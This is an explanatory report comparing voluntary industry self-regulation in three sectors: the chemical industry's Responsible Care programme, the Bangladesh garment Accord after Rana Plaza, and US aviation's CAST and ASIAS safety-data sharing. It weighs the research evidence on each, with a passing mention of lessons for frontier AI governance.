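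Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's solution relies on the fact that a company joins the programme as a whole but pollutes plant by plant. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The programme's pledge to reduce pollution then costs Dow less, so Dow is more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. Pressure on a company's other plants can therefore serve as an instrument for a plant's membership. For companies with a single plant, the researchers used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the programme began.

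The published version, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, and its pollution relative to its size by 15.1%. Pollution was falling everywhere, so these increases are relative to what member plants would have emitted had they not joined. The difference equals nearly four years of the industry's usual 4% annual decline. The earlier working paper, which used fewer plants, found no reduction on average and, in some versions of the calculation, a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size.

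The working paper also contains a figure that favours the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution relative to plant size, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members. A few very dirty plants heavily affect an average like this, so it may reflect large clean-ups at a few sites. Still, it shows how much the unfavourable verdict depends on the statistical correction.

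The correction could go wrong in at least two ways. If Dow's engineers carried new methods from New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution would fall there for reasons unrelated to membership. The programme would then look better than it was, so this error cannot explain an unfavourable result. A more worrying possibility is that all of a company's plants were dirty for the same reason, such as old equipment, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reduce this risk by accounting for each plant's earlier pollution and line of business, but they cannot rule it out.

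Together, the two studies suggest that Responsible Care probably did not cut its members' toxic releases in the 1990s. The evidence that it increased them is weaker.

### Fewer serious accidents, perhaps

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that had killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Member plants had more accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to run larger and more hazardous plants. After adjusting for this and for companies' choice to join, the researchers estimated that member plants would have had far more accidents without the programme.

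| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Estimate without the programme | Estimate with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process safety accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

These numbers cannot all be right. Every accident in the second row is also counted in the first, so the programme cannot have prevented 5.75 accidents in the second row and only 2.99 in total. The most likely explanation is that the estimates are very imprecise. The first two differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually require, and the third is not significant even at that level.

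The lower estimate, 0.66, which comes from matching, is more believable. Compared with members' actual accident rate, it means that the programme prevented roughly three in ten accidents.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme worked by making senior managers pay attention. The chief executive had to sign the annual report, plants had to audit their own safety, and at regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressed those whose companies lagged. If so, embarrassment had some effect even without inspectors.

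The same meetings and reports covered pollution, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that they could have reduced accidents alone because a company bears much of the cost of its own accidents. It may lose equipment and pay more for insurance and compensation. In the accidents that Barnett and King studied, the company responsible also lost about 1% of its market value within five days, and a further 2.6% if an employee had died. Much toxic pollution, by contrast, was legal and harmed the neighbours, so a company that reduced it would pay for the reduction but get little of the benefit.

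Preventing accidents can also cost less than cutting pollution, because managers can prevent some accidents by enforcing existing procedures, whereas a large cut in pollution often requires new equipment. Rivals' interests may also have played a part. An explosion at one company frightens other companies' investors, but routine emissions seldom make the news, so executives had more reason to press one another about explosions. These explanations all predict the same pattern, and the two studies cannot distinguish between them.

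Fatal accidents cost a company the most, so self-interest should have reduced them at least as much as other accidents. The programme had no clear effect on them, but there were too few for this to be strong evidence against the self-interest explanation.

Li and colleagues applied a similar method to accidents between 1995 and 2010 and found no significant reduction among members. They suggest that the benefit came early, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Federal process safety rules, introduced in 1992 for all firms, could have helped non-members catch up.

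It is also possible that the programme never reduced accidents much. A plant that had to install new pollution controls might have replaced some old pipes and valves at the same time. The larger estimate would then include safety improvements caused by the pollution rules rather than the programme.

Even so, the accident study is the best evidence that codes without sanctions can achieve something. If its matched estimate is about right, Responsible Care helped where safety already served members' own interests, and failed where following the code would have cost them money to benefit others.

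### How the programme protected reputations

The programme had a clearer effect on investors. After 1989, an accident at one chemical company no longer did much harm to the share prices of others. Barnett and King also found that before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association reduced the value of other chemical companies by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. That extra loss disappeared once the programme existed.

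When another company had an accident, members of the programme were no better protected than non-members. The programme seems to have limited the damage from its own members' accidents, which benefited the whole industry. Companies outside it benefited without paying, and members kept paying despite this free riding.

Barnett and King are not sure why. They found only anecdotes to support one suggestion, which is that a large chemical company can insist that its suppliers take part because chemical companies are one another's best customers.

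They think the protection came mainly from communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved the centre that connected emergency crews with experts on the chemicals involved. After touring an Exxon plant, the local city manager reported no longer having the same fears and stressed the company's openness. People who already know a plant's dangers, and what its owner does about them, may read less into an accident.

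Barnett and King did not measure how much companies told the public, so this explanation is an inference. But they checked whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster added little explanatory power.

The finding supports the critics, because it shows that companies were rewarded for safety whether or not they had become cleaner. But it does not prove that investors were wrong to feel reassured. Barnett and King wrote in 2008, when the available research had found no improvement in members' performance. If serious accidents did become less frequent at member plants, as the 2013 study suggests, investors had some reason to worry less about the next one, even if membership may have been no guide to a company's emissions.

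### The reform and its audits

By 2002 some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that laws and regulations by then covered 75% of the activities it had originally asked for, up from 13% in 1988. Barnett and King add that the programme's leaders changed, partly because research suggested that it had not reduced pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members.

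In June 2002 the association approved a requirement, effective in 2005, that every member undergo a third-party audit. Each company had to run a formal management system, in which it sets goals, acts on them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Independent, accredited auditors visit its headquarters and a sample of its plants. All members had to pass their first audit by the end of 2007, and they must renew their certificates every three years. The association also began requiring members to publish environmental data on its website.

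This addressed the complaint that nobody checked. If a lack of checking had been the main problem, members should have started to improve faster than other companies after 2005.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested whether the audits changed members' pollution. The final version of their paper covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after the audits began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years, and found no average effect distinguishable from chance.

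Their 2013 draft shows how easily such figures mislead. After 2005, members improved no faster than other plants in percentage terms, yet the gap between the two groups narrowed by about 58,000 pounds of emissions per plant. Members had been releasing more to begin with, and when two plants cut emissions by the same percentage, the one with higher emissions cuts more pounds. The draft found some signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, although the recession makes those years hard to interpret.

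The result for accidents was similar. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found that the audits had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are so rare, however, that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Those who believe in sanctions can reply that the reform did not properly test their view. The auditors checked whether a company had a management system and could show progress, but a company did not have to meet any emissions limit to keep its certificate. A badly run plant with orderly paperwork might well pass. The 2013 draft also left out plants that entered or left the programme during the period. If the audits led some poor performers to leave, membership became a more reliable signal, but a study designed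 this way could not detect that change.

That reply has some merit, but it narrows the critics' original argument. Many of them, including King and Lenox, had hoped that independent verification would make the programme work. Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, had encouraged this hope. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut their pollution more than others did. The association modelled its audits on ISO 14001 and lets members combine the two certificates. But companies volunteer for ISO 14001, whereas every Responsible Care member had to submit to an audit. The better results may therefore be partly due to the kind of company that volunteers. The chemical industry's experience suggests that an audit of procedures adds little unless the results have consequences. Comparisons between trade associations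 can test this further.

### The industry's current figures

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) and *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) give the programme's latest results. In the table, "intensity" means an amount relative to output, and a "Tier 1" event is in the most serious class of leaks and similar failures under the petroleum industry's standard.

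| Measure (member companies only) | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 process safety events | −24% |
| Injury and illness rate, employees | −26% |
| Injury and illness rate, contractors | −11% |
| Distribution incidents | −26% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | −6% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | −14% |
| Sulphur oxide intensity | −39% |
| Nitrogen oxide intensity | −15% |
| Energy intensity | −5% |

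The council also reports more than 2,000 third-party audits at members' plants since 2004, and says 88% of the Tier 1 events were low severity.

These are real improvements if the companies have reported them correctly, but they cannot show that Responsible Care was the cause. The programme was nearly 30 years old in 2017 and its audits had been compulsory for more than a decade, so the table compares one period under the programme with another. It has no figures for companies outside the programme, which may have improved just as much. A plant that switches from coal to natural gas to save money will emit less sulphur whether or not its owner has signed a code. The averages can also improve when a company with a poor record leaves the association, even if no plant has changed.

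Emissions intensity can fall while total emissions rise. If members' output grew by 20% while their greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14%, their total emissions would rise by about 3%. The figure for hazardous air pollutants is not an intensity, and it has fallen by less than 1% a year.

The council sometimes compares its members with other companies. In *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024), it cited federal labour statistics to call them three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. But the comparison does not adjust for the fact that members tend to be large and to make different products from the rest of the industry. The claim also appears to rest on ordinary workplace injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Between 1988 and 2001, serious accidents were about 40% more frequent at member plants than at others. Members' rate of serious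 accidents may have fallen below that of other companies since then, but a low rate of ordinary injuries would not prove it.

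## Enforceable contracts between brands and unions: Bangladeshi garment factories after Rana Plaza

Nobody outside the chemical industry could make a member of Responsible Care keep its promises. Many labour campaigners think such schemes fail for this reason, and that rivals' promises matter only when an outsider can enforce them. Their main example of an enforceable promise is the Bangladesh Accord, a contract that clothing brands signed with trade unions in 2013.

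A brand has little to gain by accusing a rival of neglecting its factories, because the accusation would annoy a company it has to work with and invite the same charge against itself. Unions have more reason to complain, because their members die when a factory burns or collapses. If a union can take a brand to a tribunal, the brand may have to act even when all its competitors would rather drop the matter.

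Clothing brands also lack most of what helped the nuclear operators discipline one another. They compete for the same shoppers and can move their orders to another factory or country. No regulator can shut a brand down because its supplier's building is unsafe, and no insurer requires brands to belong to a joint body to get cover. Anner (2018) writes in *Binding Power* that many garment workers still had poor conditions after more than two decades of voluntary programmes.

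### Why audits missed the danger at Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. Its owner had permission only for commercial use but had illegally altered the building to make room for industry (Bossavie, Cho and Heath 2020, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*). Five garment factories were operating inside. Cracks had appeared the day before, and the shops and bank on the lower floors stayed closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back in.

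Many large brands already monitored their Bangladeshi suppliers, and auditors had visited some of the factories in Rana Plaza. Such audits covered issues such as working hours, child labour and fire exits, but did not test whether the columns could carry the weight of the floors and machines above.

The brands also controlled the audits and kept the results to themselves. A brand that learned of a danger could move its orders elsewhere without telling the workers or the factory's other customers. Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, blames this secrecy and the lack of any role for unions.

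Moreover, a brand could audit only the factories it knew it was using. Large factories kept their prices low and met deadlines by passing work to small subcontractors, often in buildings not designed for industry. Bossavie and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors. Government inspections did little to make up for the limits of brand audits. Inspectors announced their visits in advance and had three years to return after finding violations.

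Campaigners and unions had proposed a binding agreement before Rana Plaza collapsed. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, Gap discussed it with them in 2011 and contributed to the text, but announced in October 2012 that it would run its own programme instead. After the collapse, 40 brands quickly signed the Accord, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The disaster and the publicity that followed probably explain why so many brands now accepted a binding agreement.

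### How the contract worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years. It required each brand to list all its Bangladeshi suppliers, including subcontractors, and sort them into three groups by importance. The main suppliers, which together made at least 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi output, had to accept inspections, repairs and safety training. Other large or long-term suppliers had to accept inspections and repairs. These two groups together had to make at least 65% of the brand's Bangladeshi output. Factories with small or occasional orders received a limited inspection and had to make repairs if it revealed a serious danger.

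A steering committee ran the programme. Unions and brands had up to three seats each, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for a brand, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's choice of factories or decisions to publish unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

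The inspector had to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks of a visit, and publish it with any repair plan within six weeks. The inspector could also publicly name factories that were slow to make repairs. However, the Accord kept secret which brand bought from which factory.

Each brand had to make its suppliers complete the repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory closed for building work, its workers were entitled to keep their jobs and wages for up to six months. They could also refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, a right that might have saved many lives at Rana Plaza. A factory that refused to cooperate received a warning, and if it still refused, every signatory it supplied had to stop buying from it.

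The brands also agreed to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for their main suppliers, or to help in other ways, such as lending them money. For the first two years, they would order at least as much from these factories as before, as long as the business remained commercially viable. Each brand paid towards the programme in proportion to its output in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

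A union that believed a brand had broken the contract could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to a private tribunal for binding arbitration. If the brand ignored the tribunal's ruling, the union could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce it.

### The arbitration cases of 2016 to 2018

The two global union federations that had signed the Accord, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) sets out the charges, with the brands' names blacked out. The unions accused both brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and to agree terms that let suppliers pay for the work. They asked the tribunal to order the brands to set aside money for repairs and give workers extra pay for working in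 dangerous conditions.

Both complaints had first gone to the steering committee. According to the minutes, the three union representatives thought the second complaint had merit and the three brand representatives thought it had none. Yet the two members who investigated it, one from each side, had agreed that the brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016. The chair announced that the committee could not reach a decision.

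The split is some of the best evidence for the campaigners' view, because a committee made up only of brands would presumably have dismissed the complaint. It does not prove the brand was guilty, since the union representatives may have been just as loyal to their own side.

The brands then argued that the unions had nothing to appeal against, because the committee had not made a decision. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected this argument and allowed both cases to proceed. If the brands had won, their three representatives could have blocked any case by voting together.

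The tribunal planned a hearing for March 2018, but the first brand settled in December 2017 and the second in January 2018. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* describes the second settlement as one of the largest payments a brand had made to fix dangers in its supply chain. According to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), the unions expected the two settlements to secure repairs at more than 200 factories and provide $300,000 for a workers' support fund. Both brands had met their terms by June 2018, and the tribunal closed the cases in July.

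The cases showed that a union could bring a brand before a tribunal without the other brands' consent. The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken the contract, so the cases left open how much a brand owes its suppliers. The process was also slow, taking just over two years from the first filing to the end of the cases.

The $2.3 million penalty was modest for a multinational company, and slightly less than the $2.5 million that the largest brands could owe in contributions over the Accord's five years. The tribunal also kept the brands' names confidential, which spared them most of the embarrassment.

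The brands had complained that the arbitration clause was too vague to work, but agreed to use it for these disputes. The next version of the Accord, which began in May 2018, was more specific. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) notes that the new version named The Hague as the seat of any future case and the court as its administrator.

The unions brought only two cases, though more than 200 brands had signed. Perhaps most brands complied because they feared arbitration, or perhaps the unions could not afford to bring more cases.

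### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord. Boudreau reports that they objected to the unions' involvement and to binding arbitration. In 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 mostly North American members included Walmart, Gap, Target and Costco.

The Alliance also inspected factories, required repairs and trained workers. A factory that failed to comply lost the business of every member. But no union could take an Alliance member to arbitration, and members had fewer binding obligations, including on paying for repairs. The two schemes therefore had similar power over factories, but unions had less power over Alliance brands. If that difference was decisive, the Accord's factories should have made more progress.

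Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* (2018) gives the Accord's repair rate shortly before its first term ended. The Financial Express (2018) gives the repair rate from the Alliance's final report.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | Over 200 | 29 |
| Factories covered | Over 1,600 | 600 to 700 |
| Workers covered | Over 2 million | 1.21 million |
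| Required repairs completed | 84% (April 2018) | 93% (November 2018) |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |

Both schemes repaired factories slowly, and neither had finished after five years. After four years, more than 400 Accord factories, about a quarter of the total, were close to completing their repairs, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. When the Alliance ended, 428 of its factories had completed every major item in their original repair plans. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* reports that the Alliance's repairs had sped up sharply in the last two years.

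The Alliance had the higher repair rate, but its figure dates from seven months later and covers different factories. It also covered fewer factories, and its members included some of the world's largest retailers, such as Walmart. Factories may well make repairs faster for customers that large.

Dropping factories can also raise a scheme's average repair rate without making any building safer. Suppose 75 of a scheme's 100 factories have finished 93% of their repairs and the other 25 have finished only 40%. The average is about 80%, but it rises to 93% if the scheme drops the 25 worst. The Alliance suspended 179 factories, equal to more than a quarter of the number it usually covered. The Accord's figure also leaves out factories it no longer covered, so the distortion could favour either scheme.

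Each scheme also kept its own records. In the safety committee programme that Boudreau studied, the Alliance's records listed a risk assessment at 13 factories whose committees had never done one. A couple of these factories had falsified the document. These errors concerned committees rather than building repairs, but they are a reason to be cautious about the 93% figure.

The comparison still counts against the strongest version of the campaigners' claim, because the Alliance's members got a great deal of repair work done without giving unions the power to sue them. But they might have tried less hard if the Accord had not been publishing its results in the same country and inviting comparison.

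A brand loses little by ending an order if another factory can make the same clothes. Brands may therefore be quite willing to enforce safety rules against suppliers, but resist any duty to pay for repairs. The power to sue a brand matters most for enforcing that duty to pay. Repair rates do not show whether it was met, because they do not record who paid.

### Evidence on safety, conditions and wages

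The buyers in Boudreau's randomised trial were the Alliance's members. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but the government rarely enforced the rule. Almost all the factories in the trial had a committee at the start, though many of these were barely active.

In the factories randomly assigned to enforcement, the Alliance gave committee members two days of training and made each committee write an action plan. For six months it demanded evidence of every required activity and threatened to suspend factories that repeatedly failed to provide it. The other factories joined the programme after the study.

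After about five months, compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the selected factories than in the others. A safety index, which combined an inspector's checklist with repair progress and awareness of safety, was 0.16 standard deviations higher. In the selected factories, 56% of the committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the others. About 15% fewer workers visited the factory clinic each day, though the clinic records were incomplete and this result could be due to chance. Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably fall.

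Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half of the factories and by only 0.08 in the rest, where workers also became less satisfied with their jobs. By the last visit, a few months after the intensive monitoring had ended, the selected factories still complied more than those not selected, but their lead on safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant.

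The committees did not speed up building repairs, perhaps because the remaining repairs were expensive. The trial is therefore evidence that brands can make suppliers follow a fairly cheap rule without a union contract, but not that they can get costly structural work done that way. A single brand can evidently threaten suppliers with lost business when it wants to. Boudreau cites research by Amengual and Distelhorst on Gap's suppliers, who improved after failing an audit if Gap threatened to reduce their orders.

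A second study looked at the whole industry. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour survey to compare garment workers with other workers before and after Rana Plaza. They did this both in the districts that contained most of the export factories and in the rest of the country:

effect = (change for garment workers − change for other workers, in export districts) − (the same difference in other districts)

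The first subtraction removes changes that affected every worker in the export districts, such as a local boom. The second removes changes that affected garment workers everywhere. The method assumes that, without the disaster, the gap between garment workers and others would have changed by the same amount in both sets of districts.

An index of working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, enough to lift an average job above nearly four-fifths of the others if jobs follow a bell curve. But the index covers sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts and harassment as well as injuries and hazards, so a factory could score much better without repairing its building (Nagashima 2024, *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector*).

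Wages rose by about 10%. Economists might have expected them to fall as conditions improved, because employers often have to pay more to fill unpleasant or dangerous jobs. *Policy solutions to improve working conditions in export manufacturing* (Heath, 2024) reports that migrants within Bangladesh do tend to work in garment factories with higher wages and worse conditions. One explanation for the rise is that factories had faced little competition for workers and had been paying less than they could afford. Another is that the government raised the industry's lowest minimum wage from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month soon after the disaster.

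The result for wages is less secure than the result for conditions because only the wage result changed direction between the two methods. Bossavie and colleagues' 2020 working paper compared garment workers with a mix of workers in other industries, weighted so that their earlier trends were similar. It found that conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but that women's wages had fallen by at least a fifth by 2016.

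Neither version can separate the effects of the Accord from those of the Alliance, the higher minimum wage or brands' new reluctance to use subcontractors. The research supports the view that outside pressure helped workers, but it does not show that the unions' right to sue was responsible.

### Who paid, and who was left out

Factory owners complained that foreign companies ordered the repairs and left the owners to pay for them. Bossavie and colleagues agree that factories paid for most of the work themselves, while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices. Some factories raised their workers' production targets to recover the cost, and others closed.

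This objection is largely right. The contract was clearer about what factories had to repair than about how much brands had to pay. It promised affordable terms, but so vaguely that the unions and two brands ended up in arbitration over them. The Accord's defenders can point to the arbitration settlements and to a direct financial support programme, though that programme began only as the Accord entered its final year.

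A related worry is that the reforms destroyed jobs. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimated that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer jobs by 2017. These losses are relative to a "synthetic" Bangladesh, a statistical estimate of how the industry would have grown without the disaster and the reforms.

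Bossavie and colleagues report that actual employment did not noticeably fall after the collapse. Both findings can be true if the industry stopped growing when it would otherwise have expanded. But garment employment had grown by an average of 15.5% a year since the early 1980s, and that growth might have slowed anyway. The higher minimum wage could also explain part of any loss. Some closures were desirable if the buildings were too dangerous to use.

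The schemes also reached few of the small subcontractors. Boudreau reports that together they covered 60% to 70% of the sector and left the rest to the government and the ILO. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (2018), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that the brands' efforts had made factories safer, but that thousands of other facilities still needed repairs.

The Accord formally covered subcontractors because it required brands to list them. But brands cannot list workshops that their suppliers use secretly, and they cannot threaten to withdraw orders from workshops that sell only to local shops. Brands' growing reluctance to buy from factories that subcontract may have moved some work into safer buildings, but it did not help the people who remained in these workshops. Only a government can set rules for them.

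Others resented a system in which foreign brands and unions could decide whether a Bangladeshi factory survived. Factory owners had seats on an advisory board but none on the steering committee. Defenders reply that Bangladeshi unions signed the Accord too, and that the government had failed to keep workers safe. Owners may also have objected for less principled reasons. When the government made safety committees compulsory, owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and officials took more than two years to issue the detailed rules.

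After a factory owner took the Accord to court, Bangladeshi judges ordered it to close its local operation. In 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, whose board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. This arrangement answers the complaint about foreign control, but it gives the owners a say in the inspection of their own factories.

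### The International Accord

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. The Accord's brands and unions renewed their agreement that year, and in August 2021 they replaced it with the International Accord, which has since expanded to Pakistan. In November 2023 the brands and unions renewed the International Accord for three years, with an automatic extension of three more (International Accord, 2023). Just Style reports that the Pakistani programme will run until the end of 2029.

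In September 2026 the International Accord announced that 300 brands from 26 countries had signed, the most in its history. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, where their suppliers have more than 2,000 factories and 3.4 million workers. Later that month a gas cylinder exploded at Pretty Composite Textiles, a factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, and the explosion and fire killed workers.

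The Accord's survival suggests that many brands will accept a contract that unions can enforce. But no brand has to sign, and a brand that stays out can still buy from factories that the members' inspections have made safer. Jenny Holdcroft of IndustriALL complained in 2018 that such companies were "getting a free ride". Arbitration can stop members from free riding on one another, but it applies only to companies that have signed.

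## Sharing safety data without blame: US airlines after the crashes of 1996

The unions that negotiated the Bangladesh Accord assumed that brands could find out which factories were dangerous, but would pay for repairs only under threat. Admirers of American airline safety expect an airline to fix almost any danger it knows about, because a crash kills its own customers and crew. They think airlines often miss dangers because the warning signs are scattered among rivals, so they want competitors to pool what they know and believe rankings and penalties only get in the way. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons for AI companies from aviation's voluntary programmes, and OpenAI has also cited aviation as a precedent.

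### Why blame might make flying more dangerous

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

A single airline may also see too few near misses to recognise a pattern. Suppose a confusing approach misleads one crew in 100,000. An airline that flies it 20,000 times a year will see the mistake about once in five years, and may well blame the pilot. Ten such airlines that pool their reports will see it about twice a year and can tell that something is wrong with the approach.

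Often only the crew knows that something went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) argues, in a paper published by the American road safety regulator NHTSA (2016), that people who fear punishment hide honest mistakes. Ranking airlines could also discourage reporting, because the airline whose pilots reported most candidly would look the most dangerous.

Pooling safety data also makes free riding less tempting, because an airline that learns from a rival which fixes work and which to skip may recover what it spends on safety.

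### From a thousand recommendations to one list

In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. In July a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off Long Island, killing 230. The crashes came during an unusually bad period for US airlines, which had 13 major fatal accidents with 841 deaths between July 1994 and January 1997 (AeroSafety World, 2007).

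President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which in February 1997 called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to meet the target. Its members included Boeing, Airbus, the pilots' and controllers' unions, NASA, the Department of Defense and the FAA, which regulates the airlines and runs air traffic control. Because the regulator was a full member, CAST was only partly self-regulation.

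According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, the FAA, the industry and Congress produced over a thousand safety recommendations during the 1990s, but the accident rate barely changed. Each group had tended to study a danger without involving the others whose help it needed. CAST's main contribution was a way to choose among the recommendations.

The group began with the accidents that killed the most people: crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, crashes during approach and landing, and losses of control in flight. For each type, one team of experts reconstructed past accidents step by step, listed everything that had gone wrong and proposed fixes for each problem. It then scored each fix by how many such accidents it would probably prevent. A second team asked whether the highest-scoring fixes were technically possible, affordable,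 practical, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether members could act without waiting for a lengthy rule change.

A permanent group of analysts compared the surviving projects with one another. They gave each accident from 1987 to 1996 a severity score and estimated how far each project would have reduced its risk. In simplified form:

share of past risk removed = sum of (severity × chance of prevention × share of fleet with the fix) ÷ total severity

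Suppose the record contained two crashes, with severity scores of 100 and 50. A fix with a 60% chance of preventing the first and no effect on the second would remove 60 of the 150 points, or 40% of the risk. If only half the fleet had the fix, it would remove 20%.

CAST's executive committee made the final choice of projects. Each organisation sent someone senior enough to commit it to action, and the plan for each project specified who would do what, by when and at what cost. Membership was voluntary. Discussions were confidential, and members could not pass on each other's sensitive data without permission. CAST imposed no fines, but it expected every member to support the group's decisions. By October 2007 it had adopted 65 projects and completed 40.

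The estimated savings help explain why this was enough. CAST's analysts put the cost of accident risk at $90 per flight, or $1.05 billion a year, and expected the plan to reduce it to $32 per flight. The plan would cost industry and government $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million every year. CAST also rejected expensive projects that would have added little safety. It therefore rarely had to persuade an airline to accept a large loss for the benefit of others. Responsible Care seems to have failed at that kind of persuasion.

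### Terrain warnings, from crash reports to cockpits

In December 1995 an American Airlines crew turned the wrong way near Cali, Colombia, and flew into a mountain at night, killing 159 people. The aircraft had a ground warning system, but it measured only the height above the terrain directly below, so it gave very little notice in steep country. The Cali crew had about 12 seconds. A newer system compared the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and could warn pilots of a mountain up to a minute ahead.

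CAST chose this type of accident for its first study, in autumn 1997. The team worked through ten detailed crash reports from several countries. It checked its conclusions against earlier research, including work by the Flight Safety Foundation, which had led an international task force on the problem since 1993. In November 1998 the team delivered 106 possible fixes. The second team reduced these to eight projects, including better cockpit equipment and pilot training.

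GAO found that airlines had begun installing the new warning system before the FAA made it compulsory in March 2000, and before CAST's second team issued its final report that June. About three years into the ten-year plan, FlightGlobal reported that more than 6,000 American aircraft had the system. The FAA's rule gave owners of existing aircraft until 2005 to comply.

Airlines did adopt the equipment voluntarily, but CAST was only partly responsible. The equipment already existed, and the Cali crash had shown airlines why they needed it. CAST helped by confirming that it deserved priority over dozens of other ideas. The rule then required it of any airline that might have put off the expense.

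### Who may see what in ASIAS

As fatal accidents became rarer, CAST had fewer to study and turned to near misses. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines data from many airlines. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an investigation by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the system in detail. ASIAS holds hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from over 120 million. The number of participants grew from 42 in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

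Recorder data can show that a pilot landed too fast even if the pilot never noticed, while written reports explain what the crew was thinking. Airline pilots send their reports to a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff. If the committee accepts a report, the airline and the FAA cannot use it to discipline the pilot, and federal law protects it from public disclosure. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, drugs or alcohol, or deliberate falsehood. Controllers have a similar programme. Since 1976 NASA has also run a confidential reporting system for anyone who works in aviation. Because NASA is not the regulator, people can report to it without giving the FAA their names. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the reports.

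The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, removes names from the airlines' private data and then combines the data. An airline can see its own record and how it compares with the others as a group, but not a named competitor's results. Only organisations that contribute may use the private data. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, since an airline that contributes no data learns much less.

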